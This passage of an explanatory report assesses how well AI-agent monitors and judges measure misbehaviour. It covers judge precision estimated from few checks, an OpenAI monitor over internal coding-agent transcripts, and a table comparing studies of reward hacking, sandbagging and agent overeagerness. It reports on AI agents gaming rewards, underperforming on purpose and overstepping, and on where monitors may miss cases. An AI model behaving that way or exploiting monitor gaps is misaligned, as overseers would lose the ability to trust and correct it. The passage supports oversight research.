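The wording of the rubric supports that decision, but it affects the results. The judge reported this behaviour in 31% of runs by one model, Kimi K3. If only 55% of those verdicts were right under the narrower definition, the rate would be about 17%. Anyone using the 31% figure needs to know that it includes harmless edits to notes.

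The perfect scores rest on so few checks that the true error rates could still be high. If four randomly chosen positive verdicts are all correct, the precision of such verdicts could still be as low as 47%, with 95% confidence. If three negative verdicts are all correct, as many as 63% of such verdicts could still be wrong. As the researchers explain, ten checks per judge can reveal a badly miscalibrated judge but can't estimate its error rate precisely. The checks here did reveal an ambiguity in the definition. The rates of agent behavior were measured in staged situations, so they don't show how often agents do these things in ordinary use.

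### A monitor for a laboratory's own agents

AI companies can monitor far more transcripts than outside researchers can. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI ran a monitoring system on tens of millions of transcripts from its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which OpenAI escalated to its safety and security teams for review, and none reached the highest severity level.

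If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, the system raised these alerts in at most one transcript in 20,000. People can check every alert when there are so few, but the alerts don't measure the rate of natural misbehaviour because many came from employees deliberately testing the system. Such tests can help measure recall if the company records how many there were and how many the system missed.

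OpenAI says the system flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others. Employee reports act as a second detector, as in capture–recapture, and full overlap would give an estimated recall of 100%. This estimate is less reliable if there were few reports. If there were ten, recall on similar cases could still be as low as 74%. Employees are also more likely to notice conspicuous misbehaviour, which may be easier for the system to detect.

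None of this rules out cases that both employees and the system missed, including ones at the highest level. By the rule of three, even a random audit of 3,000 unflagged transcripts that found no misbehaviour would be consistent with up to 20,000 missed cases among 20 million transcripts.

### Quantities estimated in each study

This table covers the four research studies.

| Study | Precision | Recall | Prevalence | Reviewer agreement |
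|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's MALT | Not for ordinary use, although it can be calculated for an assumed prevalence | 87% for reward hacking and 78% for sandbagging, on found or prompted events | No | No |
| Transluce | No | No | Flag rates of 1.9% and 1.8% for severe cases in public sessions, not corrected for errors | No |
| Tang and colleagues | 93%, from 200 random episodes | Only a completeness rating, averaging 1.77 out of 2 on 30 sessions | Only for misbehaviour to which users objected | Experts agreed on 194 of 200 episodes |
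| *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* | 55–100%, from ten checks per judge | 100% for each judge, from the same checks | Only in staged situations | One person agreed with the judges in 25 of 28 decided cases, with no second person to compare |
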